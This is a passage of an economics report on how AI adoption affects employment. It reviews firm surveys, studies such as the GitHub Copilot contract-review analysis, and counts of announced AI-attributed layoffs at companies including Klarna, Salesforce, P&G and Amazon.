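Some of the labor that AI saves is done by people outside the company. Novo Nordisk used the time that AI saved its writers to take back work it had been paying specialist agencies to do. One hospital system in Armstrong and Shah's study tried sending recordings of patients' visits to an office abroad, where staff turned them into medical notes, and later tried AI for the same job. A Texas wholesaler uses AI for one-off projects that it might otherwise have given to outside professionals.

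All three could truthfully tell a survey that AI had not reduced their employment. Any job losses would occur at their suppliers, which might attribute them to losing a customer. The change could also be abrupt for the supplier, because a client can end a contract without paying severance or waiting for people to leave.

### Young firms, growing firms and large firms

Younger firms are more likely to use AI, but their age may not be the reason. In the UK data, Yotzov and colleagues found that older firms and firms with older directors used AI less. When they compared firms that were similar in other ways, the clearest predictors of AI use were the number of employees, output per worker, average pay and the age of the directors, but no longer the age of the firm. An old firm with young directors may therefore adopt AI sooner than a new one run by people near retirement.

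Size counteracts the effect of age on AI adoption, because older firms tend to be larger and larger firms adopt more. McElheran and colleagues (2025) describe this tension in a study of US manufacturing. Large, established firms can spread the cost of AI over more output and often have better data and management systems, but change is harder for them than for newcomers. In early US data, large firms led in adoption, but fast-growing start-ups were also notably likely to use AI in production.

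Firms' expectations about staffing depend more on their growth than on their age. In the UK data, firms whose employment was growing in 2025 expected AI to reduce their staff by less than other firms did, and larger firms expected bigger reductions. This fits the earlier reasoning that a growing firm can move people from surplus posts to other work. It also agrees with the US survey of finance chiefs in the Atlanta Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace* (2026), which found little sign of near-term job losses from AI, but larger companies in particular expected to move from routine clerical jobs towards more technical ones.

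Calder's order desk does routine clerical work in a large firm with flat sales, and all three traits place it in the group that expects the most change. However, fast growth may make executives optimistic about everything, including jobs.

### The productivity J-curve

New technology can lower a firm's productivity before raising it. Economists call this the productivity J-curve because a graph of productivity over time dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly like a J.

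Suppose Calder's 400 clerks handle 4,000 orders a day, or ten each. While the company rebuilds the order desk around AI, 40 of them test software and correct records instead. The other 360 handle 3,600 orders, so output falls to nine orders per employee. Once the new system works, 340 people handle all 4,000 orders, or nearly 12 each. The dip is partly an accounting effect, because the 40 testers are producing a working system, which is valuable but does not count as output.

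In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran and colleagues looked for this pattern in detailed Census data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. They found that using AI in production lowered productivity and profits in the short run, with gains coming later. Factories using AI also held more half-finished goods and bought more robots, signs that they were changing how they worked. The early losses were largest at older businesses.

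The factories also cut jobs during this early period, while the firms were still doing worse than before. In the fixed-cost model, by contrast, a firm lets posts that the technology has made surplus accumulate before cutting them. An old firm might therefore cut staff because reorganizing has hurt its profits, before AI has saved it anything. If so, some job losses could come early in the reorganization instead of years later.

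It is unclear whether these findings apply to offices, because industrial AI often comes with machinery and is therefore closer to the installed equipment of earlier decades than to a chatbot subscription. The period from 2017 to 2021 also includes the start of the pandemic, and data from only those two years cannot show whether a factory's staff left steadily or all at once.

A dip could also delay job cuts. If Calder has to keep up with 4,000 orders a day while 40 clerks test software, it needs more people for a while, as AT&T's exchanges did before a cutover. Flat or rising staffing in the first years of AI use would then be a poor predictor of staffing once the system works.

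### Staffing at new firms

A new firm can use AI to start with fewer workers, which affects employment without any existing employer cutting jobs. If it opens with 20 people where a similar firm would once have needed 40, it adds 20 jobs to the economy instead of 40.

Surveys of existing firms miss both numbers. Barrero and colleagues note that their estimates leave out jobs at future firms and extra demand from higher incomes, so they think the estimates make AI's effect on employment look worse than it will be. They are right that Pell's 20 jobs belong in the total, but their survey cannot show whether new firms now create fewer jobs than they used to. This could matter a great deal, since young firms have driven much of US job growth.

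Individual firms report different effects of AI on hiring. Rob Roy, a small communications consultancy that Schatsky interviewed, uses AI to serve more clients without adding staff. A small professional services firm in Texas told the Dallas Fed that AI was raising its sales and profits, so it could hire more people. Both firms already existed, so these cases don't show how many people a new competitor would start with.

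To see whether AI has changed how many people new firms employ, researchers would have to compare new firms of the same age and in the same industry before and after capable AI became available. An average across all new firms could mislead. If more restaurants and fewer software companies opened one year, average staffing could rise even if every software company started with half as many people.

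### What executives can foresee

Executives expect AI to affect employment much more than it has so far. Across the four countries, more than 90% told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment at their firms over the past three years. Over the next three years, they expected it to lower employment by 0.7% on average, with declines of 1.2% in the United States and 1.4% in the UK. The UK figure was up from 0.8% in early 2025. In the Texas survey, 10% of AI-using firms said AI had reduced their need for workers, but 29% expected it to do so over the next few years. Among firms still planning to adopt AI, only 13% expected this.

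So far, fewer firms have reported such changes than expected them. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organization's staff within a year, but only 14% said in 2026 that it had. Even so, the share expecting reductions in the following year rose to 39%. The Census data may show a similar pattern. Healthcare Economist's *Impact of AI on the economy* quotes a 2024 analysis in which about 5% of firms using AI said it had changed their employment and about 12% expected it to soon. SIEPR still puts the share of firms reporting any effect on employment at 5%, split equally between gains and losses, though the two 5% figures may not cover the same firms.

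Two explanations fit expectations that rise every year while little happens. Executives may overrate AI, perhaps because they hear a great deal about it. They used it themselves for only about an hour and a half a week on average, and 28% did not use it at work at all. Or they may be right about the cuts but wrong about the timing, as would happen if firms kept postponing a reorganization while surplus jobs built up.

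Yotzov and colleagues defend the judgment of the executives they surveyed by showing that past forecasts of sales and employment closely matched what happened a year later. This is a good reason to trust the executives' employment forecasts, but a weaker reason to trust their estimates of how much of the change will be due to AI, because nobody can observe how many people the same firm would have employed without it. Firms have become better at predicting whether they will use AI, which is easier than predicting how it will affect their payroll. According to TechInformed, in 2023 they expected the share of users to rise by over a quarter in six months and it rose by 14%, but by late 2025 their forecasts were close to the actual figures.

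US workers in a survey of about 3,000 expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while US executives expected a fall of 1.2%. Workers know more about which parts of their jobs AI can do, but executives decide how many people to employ and may have plans they have not announced.

Even the executives' figure is small compared with normal turnover. A fall of 1.2% over three years averages 0.4% a year, which a firm losing 10% of its staff annually could manage by leaving one vacancy in 25 unfilled.

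But the average can hide large cuts at a few firms, and the survey's design makes them harder to see. Executives chose from five answers, and the lowest was a fall in employment of more than 5%, which Yotzov and colleagues counted as 7.5%. A firm planning to cut 6% of its staff therefore looks the same as one planning to cut 40%. About 8% of firms across the four countries gave this answer. If their true average were 15%, the expected fall in employment would be 1.3% instead of 0.7%, and the extra losses would all be at the firms most likely to restructure.

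## Company records before and after adopting AI

Economists can estimate how AI affects a firm's employment by linking records of when the firm adopted AI to records of its staff, then comparing the firm with similar ones that had not adopted AI. They can do this more accurately than executives answering surveys, who have to guess how many people their firm would employ without AI. Several studies from 2026 use this method, but their results differ on whether firms grow faster or slower after adopting AI.

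Finding similar firms to compare is hard because companies choose when to adopt AI, and their reasons, such as rapid growth or a plan to cut costs, also affect hiring. The most convincing study uses adoption dates that depended partly on an old contract.

### Contract reviews as adoption dates

Raymond and Dillon studied 5,414 companies that were paying for GitHub, a platform where programmers store and check code, before it launched the business version of Copilot in January 2023. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.) The average company was 47 years old and had about 8,300 employees. Together, they employed 38% of US programmers.

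At companies like these, legal, security and purchasing staff have to approve a new tool before programmers can install it. These staff already meet for the scheduled review of the GitHub contract, usually once a year. GitHub and its customers had set the review dates before Copilot went on sale to businesses. A company with a review in February 2023 therefore had an easy opportunity to buy Copilot nine months before a company with a review in November, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans.

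The reviews affected when companies bought Copilot. In each month before a review, about 4% of companies without Copilot bought it, and the rate jumped in the month of the review. A year after their review, companies were 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies still waiting for theirs.

The comparison is valid only if companies with early and late reviews would otherwise have hired in similar ways. The two groups had similar industries, growth and staff. The companies with early reviews were larger because GitHub's salespeople had pursued the biggest contracts at the start of the year, but the results hardly changed after allowing for different trends by size and industry.

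Hiring might also fall after any contract review if reviews coincide with annual budgets. Raymond and Dillon found no such drop after reviews held before Copilot's launch, although they could follow those companies for only two quarters. If the companies had been cutting back everywhere after the launch, they probably would have hired fewer accountants, but they did not.

### From a 7.6% fall to a 29% fall

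Twelve months after a review, companies were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month than companies still waiting for theirs. This average includes many companies whose decision the review did not change, either because they would have bought Copilot by then anyway or because they still had not bought it.

A year after their reviews, about 19 of every 100 companies have Copilot only because of the review. If a review affects hiring only through Copilot, the other 81 hire as many people as they would have without the review. The 19 must then account for the whole fall in average hiring, so their own hiring must have fallen by roughly five times as much as the average for all 100.

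The calculation is

effect on companies that the review led to adopt = average effect on all reviewed companies ÷ extra share of companies that adopted

Raymond and Dillon measure changes in hiring in natural logarithms, which are close to percentages only when the changes are small. They do the calculation once with monthly data and once with quarterly data.

| | Monthly data, after 12 months | Quarterly data, after four quarters |
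|---|---|---|
| Average change in log hiring | −0.079 (a 7.6% fall) | −0.073 (a 7.0% fall) |
| Extra share of companies with Copilot | 0.193 | 0.215 |
| Change divided by share | −0.41 | −0.34 |
| Fall in hiring at companies that the review led to adopt | 34% | 29% |

The 7.6% fall therefore scales up to 34%. The study's headline figure of 29% comes from the quarterly data. A company that used to hire 55 technical workers a quarter would hire 39 after a 29% fall.

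Scaling the 7.6% fall in hiring up to 29% also increases the uncertainty. The 7.6% fall is barely statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval around the 29% runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The evidence that hiring fell is therefore stronger than the evidence about how far it fell. The 29% also applies only to companies whose decision to adopt AI depended on a routine meeting, and the keenest buyers may have responded differently.

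### A set date and a slow response

Hiring began to slip about five months after the review, and the gap mostly widened over the rest of the year. Job advertisements also fell, by about 14% after four quarters, although that estimate is less certain. Vacancies stayed open no longer than before, which suggests that companies wanted fewer people and were not struggling to find them. The share of companies that hired at least one technical worker in a given month barely changed, so complete hiring freezes do not explain the fall.

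After a year, departures of technical workers were 2.9% higher and technical headcount was 1.6% lower, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. The average company had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month. A 7.6% drop in hiring means 1.35 fewer hires a month, or 16 a year, which is 2% of the technical staff. Raymond and Dillon estimate that a shortfall of this size would have to last about two years before it showed up clearly in their headcount data.

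This fits the gradual claim well, because companies adopted AI at an identifiable time but their staffing adjusted over months through slower hiring.

The study is weaker evidence against large cuts at a few companies. If one reviewed company in fifty had made layoffs that raised its separations to five times the normal level, the study's average would have risen by about 3%, close to the increase that Raymond and Dillon measured and could not distinguish from zero. For the companies that the review led to adopt, the confidence interval includes a rise in separations of almost 90%. Layoffs were clearly not the usual response to Copilot, but the data cannot rule out layoffs at some companies.

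### Fewer junior programmers

The fall in hiring was concentrated among junior workers in jobs that consist largely of coding. Raymond and Dillon had a language model read descriptions of jobs that began before 2023 and estimate how much of each job Copilot could help with. The average estimate ranged from 47% for software engineers to 5% for design engineers. The combination of a high score and a junior position predicted a fall in hiring, but neither did alone.

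At companies that adopted Copilot because of the review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by an estimated 40%, while hiring of experienced engineers showed no clear change. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the four most coding-heavy roles. Adoption reduced this share to an estimated 52%.

Companies became choosier about experienced software engineers. After a review, new hires at this level had finished their first degree 1.3 years earlier on average, and the share with a graduate degree was 4.7 percentage points higher. Companies hired about 13% fewer experienced engineers from outside but filled as many of these positions internally as before.

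One explanation is that junior programmers are often assigned well-defined pieces of code, which a company can easily separate from the rest of the work. Experienced engineers also design systems and are responsible for the results. Garicano, Li and Wu draw this distinction between jobs that are easy to split and jobs that are not.

A company that simply recruits fewer beginners never has to identify a surplus post.

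### Growing firms adopt first

Companies that later bought Copilot had increased their headcount by 10.5% in the year to September 2022, before they could buy it. Headcount at the other companies in the study had grown by 5.4%. Economists call this kind of existing difference between adopters and other companies selection, and Dutch firms that automated showed the same pattern.

Raymond and Dillon show how misleading results can be if researchers ignore a company's life-cycle phase. They compared companies that eventually bought AI with those that did not, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In this comparison, AI seems to reduce technical hiring by about 10% but increase technical headcount by about 7%, so researchers could reach opposite conclusions depending on which number they reported.

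A hiring boom can leave a company with lower hiring but a larger workforce, even if AI has no effect. For example, a company with 100 programmers might hire 30 in 2021 and 10 a year after that, while 10 leave every year. Its annual hiring falls by two-thirds after 2021, but its headcount stays at 120, up from 100 before the boom. Someone who carelessly compared its records before and after it adopted AI would attribute both changes to AI.

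Selection can also make AI look worse for jobs than it is, if firms that had already decided to shrink are among the buyers.

### Small firms that spend heavily on AI

In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) found that some firms grew faster after adopting AI. The three economists work for Ramp, a spending-management company, and Revelio Labs, which compiles employment histories from online profiles. Raymond and Dillon also used Revelio's data, so the way the two studies count staff does not explain why they disagree.

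The Ramp study covers 21,559 US firms. A firm counts as an adopter from the start of the first three-month run in which it spent at least $100 a month on AI. In those three months, the third of adopters that spent the most per employee paid an average of about $34 per employee a month, while the others paid less than $3. Over the next two years, headcount at the heavy spenders was on average 10.2% higher than at the comparison firms, and entry-level headcount was 12% higher. The light spenders showed no detectable change in either.

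Because adopters were already growing faster, Kharazian and colleagues compared them with firms that would adopt later and then spend a similar amount per employee. This is much better than comparing them with firms that never adopt, but it does not explain why one firm adopts this year and another next year. A start-up that has just raised money might buy AI tools and hire ten people in the same quarter. Venture capital funds had backed 34% of adopters, compared with 9.5% of firms that never adopted.

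There are signs that this problem remains. In 3 of the 11 months checked before adoption, the heavy spenders' headcount already differed measurably from the comparison firms'. The estimated gain also continues to grow, reaching 57% after two years, which is a large effect to attribute to software that initially cost $34 per employee a month. Few firms had used AI for that long, so the two-year figure is very uncertain. The result for the information sector, which includes software and media firms, is more convincing. Heavy spenders there had 13.4% more staff, with no measurable difference beforehand. No other sector showed a statistically significant gain.

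The results may also differ because the studies looked at different kinds of firms. The heavy spenders had an average of 27 employees, so a 10% gain is fewer than three people. A difference between small, growing firms and large, established ones would fit the life-cycle idea, but neither study tests it directly.

Headcount also leaves out freelancers. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used Ramp's records to compare firms' spending on AI and on labor. Kharazian and colleagues report that firms that had relied heavily on online freelancers later adopted AI more intensively and spent less on freelancers. For each dollar less they spent on freelancers, they spent only about three cents more on AI. A firm can cut freelancers abruptly without the change appearing in its own employment records.

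### Listed companies before and after ChatGPT

In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) studied transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, from 13,331 larger listed companies around the world between 2010 and 2025. They used a language model to find statements that a company was already using or investing in AI. The model agreed with human readers on 87% of a test sample. A company counted as an adopter once it had made such statements in two quarters in a row. Rice and Guerrini matched 1,296 adopters with similar companies that never met this standard.

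The table shows how much faster or slower the adopters grew than their matches, in percentage points a year.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.3 (not significant) | −0.7 |
| Revenue | −1.8 | +0.7 (not significant) |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 | +1.6 (marginally significant) |

Rice and Guerrini see an investment phase, in which companies paid for AI without cutting staff, followed by the first signs that AI was replacing labor. They link the earlier dip in revenue to the productivity J-curve. But the study splits the data by calendar date, not by how long each company had used AI. A company that adopted AI in late 2023 appears only in the later period, including its first months with the technology. The change could therefore reflect better AI, even if no company moved from experimentation to cost optimization.

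The evidence for a change in employment growth is also weak. The two estimates differ by less than half a percentage point, which is smaller than either estimate's margin of error. The change in revenue per employee is much clearer.

Even taken at face value, the later effect is small. At a company with 10,000 employees, growth 0.7 percentage points slower means 70 fewer jobs a year, which ordinary attrition could easily cover. The slowdown averaged about one point across the full period, appeared within a year of adoption and lasted for at least three years, which looks more like restrained hiring than a single round of cuts. As with the Copilot study, though, cuts at different companies in different quarters could produce the same average. Rice and Guerrini also warn that some companies may start talking about AI just as they begin a restructuring they had already planned.

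*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the stage a company has reached. The study used a language model to score AI adoption in the annual reports of 510 large US companies from 2016 to 2025. Scores run from 1 (no sign of adoption), through exploration and pilots, to 5 (AI is central to the business). A company scores 4 if it uses AI in production and expects a financial result, such as lower costs or higher revenue. In 2025, 21% of the companies scored 4 or 5.

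Outside the technology sector, companies had about 6% fewer employees in years when they scored 4 for AI adoption than in years when they scored 1, after allowing for changes that affected all companies. This is suggestive because 4 is the closest score to the cost-optimization phase. But companies had about 20% more employees at a score of 5, which only 19 companies outside technology reached. In the technology sector, headcount was higher at every level of adoption above the lowest.

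Yu and colleagues think these differences probably exist because larger companies, which have more data and can spread the cost over more sales, adopt AI earlier. For AI to have caused the differences, it would have to shrink ordinary companies slightly at one stage and enlarge them greatly at the next. Yu and colleagues treat all their results as correlations, so their study cannot show that deep adoption protects jobs.

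### Danish workplaces

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024, asking whether their employers encouraged them to use chatbots. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI could affect strongly, including software developers, office clerks and customer support staff. The researchers linked the answers to government records of pay, hours and employment through December 2024.

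After ChatGPT's release, employment changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces. They hired as many people, lost as many and employed as many young workers as one would expect without AI. The results were the same where employers also provided their own chatbot and training. The study also rules out average effects of more than 2% on the earnings of individual users.

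People who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than people who neither used them nor were encouraged to. The whole gap existed before ChatGPT, so this is another case of selection.

One explanation for the lack of change is that workers put the time they saved into other tasks, as 85% of chatbot users said they did. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking the AI's writing or drawing up rules for its use. High adjustment costs are a less convincing explanation, because hiring and firing cost little in Denmark.

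This is roughly what one would expect in the experimentation phase. The records cannot show how valuable the other tasks are. If those tasks resemble Calder's backlog of customer records, some of these jobs could become surplus later even if AI does not advance further.

The Danish and Copilot studies agree more than their headlines suggest, since both found no clear change in total staffing. Raymond and Dillon found that hiring fell in one narrow group, junior workers who mostly write code. Software developers are only one of the 11 occupations in the Danish study, and its estimates for single occupations are less precise.

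### Young workers and interest rates

The best-known evidence of job losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), which did not observe which firms had adopted AI. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen instead used records from ADP, a US payroll company, to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Kharazian and colleagues report the paper's estimate that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by about 16% after ChatGPT's release.

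One objection is that higher interest rates may explain the fall in technical hiring. In Raymond and Dillon's data, hiring began to fall in March 2022, the month the US central bank started raising rates rapidly. That was eight months before the release of ChatGPT and ten months before the business version of Copilot. Expensive borrowing discourages projects that take years to pay off, including much software development. Young people suffer first when hiring slows because more of them are looking for a job.

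Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen can answer part of this objection because they compare occupations within each firm, which controls for firm-wide changes. This removes the effect of higher interest rates if a firm responds by cutting hiring equally in every occupation, but not if it cancels software projects and keeps recruiting for other work. The most exposed occupations would then lose more jobs for a reason unrelated to AI.

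Raymond and Dillon's results suggest that this second possibility matters. Average technical hiring at the companies they studied fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024 (the match with their estimate for Copilot is a coincidence). They attribute 10% of that fall to Copilot if they count only the average effect of a review, and 51% if they assume every adopter responded as strongly as the companies that adopted it because of a review. The rest could come from higher interest rates, the end of the pandemic hiring boom, changes in how software research is taxed or other uses of AI.

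Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in early-career employment in exposed occupations in Denmark. But the fall was the same at workplaces that had adopted chatbots and those that had not, so adoption did not cause it. Either something else did, or employers were hiring fewer young people in anticipation of AI, whether or not they had started using it. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that their comparison would miss this effect of anticipation.

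Anticipation would also reverse the order of events in the discrete claim. If firms stopped filling posts before AI could do the work, surplus posts would not accumulate. Firms that overestimated the technology would later have to resume hiring.

SIEPR concludes that AI may be partly responsible for the difficult job market facing new graduates, though its effect on total employment is probably small. That seems fair. The Copilot study is good evidence that AI reduced hiring of junior programmers at some large companies, but much weaker evidence that AI explains the whole fall in young people's employment.

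### Tools that came later

Most of this evidence concerns chatbots and software that suggests code, because the Danish data end in December 2024 and the Copilot data in June 2025. Agents that can finish tasks lasting a day or more came later. Two of Copilot's main rivals, Claude Code and Cursor, introduced their plans for businesses in August and October 2025. Raymond and Dillon note that the best models solved under 5% of the problems on a benchmark of real programming problems in 2023 and nearly 80% by early 2026.

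The Ramp study comes closest to covering these tools, because its data run to February 2026 and firms that spent more per employee were more likely to buy coding agents or build AI into their own software. But the heavy spenders had been using AI for only 13 months on average, so the data include the early months of capable agents at best. Those firms' growth is a reason to doubt that heavy use of AI always reduces staffing, but it doesn't show how agents will affect staffing at large companies with flat sales.

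Raymond and Dillon think agents could replace more of the work junior engineers do and start to affect experienced engineers as well. They also think hiring might recover, because companies may have expected too much from the first tools or may run short of senior engineers after years of recruiting too few beginners.

Software suppliers sell new AI products and upgrades at scheduled contract reviews, so researchers could check whether companies that buy AI agents at a review slow their hiring again or make large cuts later. To tell the two apart, they would need to publish the share of companies that lose a tenth or more of their staff in a single quarter, alongside the average change in staff numbers.

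## Announced AI layoffs and company case histories

Company records give good averages, but those averages can hide a few large layoffs. Public announcements show large layoffs, but companies rarely announce that they have left a vacancy unfilled.

The standard count of announced US job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Every month it adds up the cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023.

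### From 38,579 cuts in May to 1,265 in October

A job cut is AI-attributed if the employer names AI as a reason for it, whether or not AI does the work. Employers announced 38,579 such cuts in May, the most in any month so far, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026). The number fell to 1,265 in October and then rose to 20,992 in November, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

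| 2026 | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 12,304 | 156,742 | 8% |
| March | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% |
| April | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August | 3,462 | 52,881 | 7% |
| September | 3,961 | 43,281 | 9% |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
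| Eleven months | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2026) provides the AI figure for March, and CME Group (2026) provides the one for April. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) covers June, *Challenger Report July 2026* covers July, and *Challenger Report August 2026* covers August. The September total comes from CBS News' *U.S. layoffs in 2026 are down nearly 40% from last year* (2026). Subtracting the known months from the running totals gives the AI figures for September and for January and February combined.

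Employers attributed 160% more job cuts to AI than in the first eleven months of 2025. Over the same period, they announced 41% fewer cuts overall, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. More than half of that drop came from government, which had announced mass cuts to the federal workforce in early 2025. Excluding government, announced cuts still fell by just over a fifth.

Official figures also showed few layoffs. In October, *Labor Department marks low layoffs milestone* (Brown, 2026) reported that new claims for unemployment benefits had stayed below 200,000 a week in a run rarely seen in modern history. This is strong evidence against a general wave of layoffs, but AI layoffs on the scale that employers announced would barely change the total. If everyone in May's count of announced AI layoffs had lost their job and claimed benefits that month, they would have added fewer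 than 9,000 claims a week.

The monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI was just as uneven the year before. Employers attributed 31,039 cuts to AI in October 2025, more than half of the year's 54,836, according to Fortune (2025). In December they attributed 142. AI did not become far less capable between those two months, so the swings must come from when companies decide to cut jobs, how they explain the cuts and which companies happen to announce them.

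### What goes into the count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas classifies job cuts by the reasons employers give. In July 2026, the card company Visa announced a 7% staff reduction and linked it to a push for efficiency in which AI would reshape work, so Challenger counted those cuts as AI. Cuts at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, were harder to classify. Montefiore eliminated 12 nursing posts after adopting software from a supplier that advertises its AI tools. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, and hospital leaders called that misleading. Challenger put the cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", a label it uses when an employer blames new technology and only hints at AI.

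Challenger applied the "possibly AI" label to 20,219 cuts in 2025 but to only 12 in the first eight months of 2026. Without these cuts, employers blamed AI for more than twice as many cuts in those eight months as in all of 2025. With them included in both years, the increase is 55%. Some of the apparent growth may therefore come from companies citing AI for cuts they would previously have attributed to "technology".

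The count is also a poor measure of pace, because Challenger records the full announced figure even when a plan runs for several years. CME Group warns that the count doesn't separate layoffs from attrition, or cuts planned for next month from those planned for much later, and that it leaves out jobs that companies eliminate in small batches over a long period. CME Group also notes that an announcement can include vacancies the company never filled and hiring plans it has dropped, and that the company may never carry it out.

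Suppose Calder decides to remove 60 order-desk posts over eighteen months by not replacing people who leave. The order desk shrinks at the same pace whether or not Calder announces the plan, but the count of announced AI layoffs rises by 60 in March only if Calder tells investors that month.

### A few employers behind the peaks

Technology companies accounted for most of the May peak. They announced 38,242 cuts for all reasons that month, their most since August 2024. Financial technology companies announced another 5,731, mostly citing AI.

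In May, CBS News reported that the accounting software maker Intuit was cutting 3,000 people, or 17% of its staff, and that Meta had begun laying off 8,000. The networking equipment maker Cisco also announced thousands of cuts. Intuit's cuts equal 8% of Challenger's AI count for May. Meta's equal 21% of it, or 37% of the April count if Challenger recorded them a month earlier. Even without these two companies, May would have had the highest count of the year.

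November's cuts appear much more concentrated in one employer, the household goods maker Procter & Gamble (P&G). P&G said it wanted 20% to 30% fewer people working in product supply by 2030. It gave AI as one of the reasons, according to Human Resources Director. Blumenfeld reports 16,807 cuts at consumer products companies that month, the sector's highest figure since at least 2012. Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Insurers announced a record 5,711 cuts, and Allstate cited AI as a factor in its own.

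If P&G accounted for 10,000 of the Ohio cuts, for example, and Challenger attributed all of them to AI, a single plan would make up almost half of November's AI count. If those cuts were instead spread evenly to the end of 2030, they would come to about 200 a month, and November's AI count would be about 11,200, similar to July's.

P&G might not need to lay off many people to meet its target. To shrink by 20% to 30% in four years, a workforce has to lose 5.4% to 8.5% of its people each year. If 10% leave each year anyway, the company can replace some of them and still meet the target, provided the departures are from the right plants and jobs. Such a slow decline would be good evidence for the claim of gradual change, even though it appears as a shock in the monthly count.

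P&G had already announced cuts in August, when it and the cosmetics company Estée Lauder drove the consumer products total to 10,057. Employers in all industries attributed only 3,462 cuts to AI that month, so consumer products companies must have given other reasons for most of their August cuts.

### Reductions without an announcement

Some companies slow their hiring because of AI and have no layoff number to announce. In *Fired by AI, Rehired by Reality*, a paper for an Egyptian think tank, Abdel-Fattah (2026) describes a rule at Shopify, which makes software for online shops. For more than a year, teams have had to show that AI cannot do a job before they ask to hire someone. In another example, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors in February 2026 that AI had already displaced workers at the bank, which was moving them to other roles.

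Neither policy produces layoffs for Challenger to count, although JPMorgan's staffing can still fall if people leave faster than the bank creates new roles.

Goldman Sachs researchers estimated that AI had reduced US job growth by roughly 16,000 jobs a month over the past year, CBS News reported in May. Announced job cuts attributed to AI averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026. The figures are close by coincidence, since the first includes people whom companies never hired and the second includes cuts that may not happen until 2030.

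### Klarna and Block

The Swedish payments company Klarna shrank from 5,500 employees to 3,400, a fall of 38%, mainly through attrition. Block, a US payments company, cut about 40% of its staff in 2026, and HR Dive (2026) lists it among companies that announced AI-driven layoffs.

Block's and Klarna's workforce reductions were almost the same size but happened at very different speeds. A company that freezes all hiring needs almost five years to shrink by 40% if 10% of its people leave each year, and more than two years if 20% leave. Block therefore needed layoffs to make a cut of that size in one round, whereas Klarna could wait for people to leave and never had to dismiss thousands at once.

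Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was handling as much customer service work as 700 full-time employees. That is only a third of the 2,100 posts that disappeared. Other uses of AI may account for some of the rest. Ordinary cost-cutting may also have contributed, since a company that stops hiring loses people from every department, including those where AI has changed little.

By mid-2025, Klarna was recruiting people for customer service again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said customers should always be able to reach a person and acknowledged that the focus on immediate savings had harmed quality, according to Abdel-Fattah. Klarna only partly reversed course, since it kept its AI assistant. The case also shows a weakness of cutting staff through attrition. The company avoids severance pay and bad publicity, but it doesn't choose who leaves and may find out only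 later that it needed them.

### Salesforce's support department

The business software company Salesforce has linked AI more clearly to a particular group of jobs, its support staff. In 2025, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said AI had helped reduce their number from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads", according to Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs*.

A 44% fall in staff in the department that uses the technology is better evidence of automation than a company-wide cut. However, Salesforce sells AI for customer support, so Benioff had a commercial reason to credit the software. The department's figures also don't measure how many people Salesforce dismissed, because some may have moved to other jobs there. In that case, the department shrank much more than the company did.

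The table compares Klarna and Salesforce with Amazon and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia.

| Company | Use of AI | Explanation by the company | Fall in staff | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Assistant for customer service | Doing more with less | 5,500 to 3,400, mainly by attrition | Recruiting customer service staff again by mid-2025 |
| Salesforce | AI for customer support | AI reduced the need for support staff | Support department from 9,000 to about 5,000 | No confirmed reversal by mid-2026 |
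| Amazon | Wide use across the company | Efficiency from AI, then culture and management layers | Layoffs of 14,000, then 16,000 three months later | No known reversal by mid-2026 |
| Commonwealth Bank | Voice bot for customers' calls | Posts no longer needed | 45 posts | Bank reversed the cut |

### Amazon and the cost of AI investment

Amazon was growing when it announced 14,000 job cuts in October 2025 and 16,000 more in late January 2026. Revenue at its cloud computing business, which sells computing power for AI, rose 24% in the last quarter of 2025.

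Amazon's explanation for its layoffs changed. In June 2025, chief executive Andy Jassy told staff that the company expected its corporate workforce to shrink as AI made it more efficient. After the first round of layoffs, he instead blamed "culture" and the layers of management that had built up during years of rapid growth, as Zillman (2026) reports in *'AI-washing' and 'forever layoffs'*. Both explanations could be true, because a company that reorganizes its management may also remove posts that AI has made surplus, as models of fixed adjustment costs predict. Jassy's statements don't show how many of the 30,000 posts were cut for each reason.

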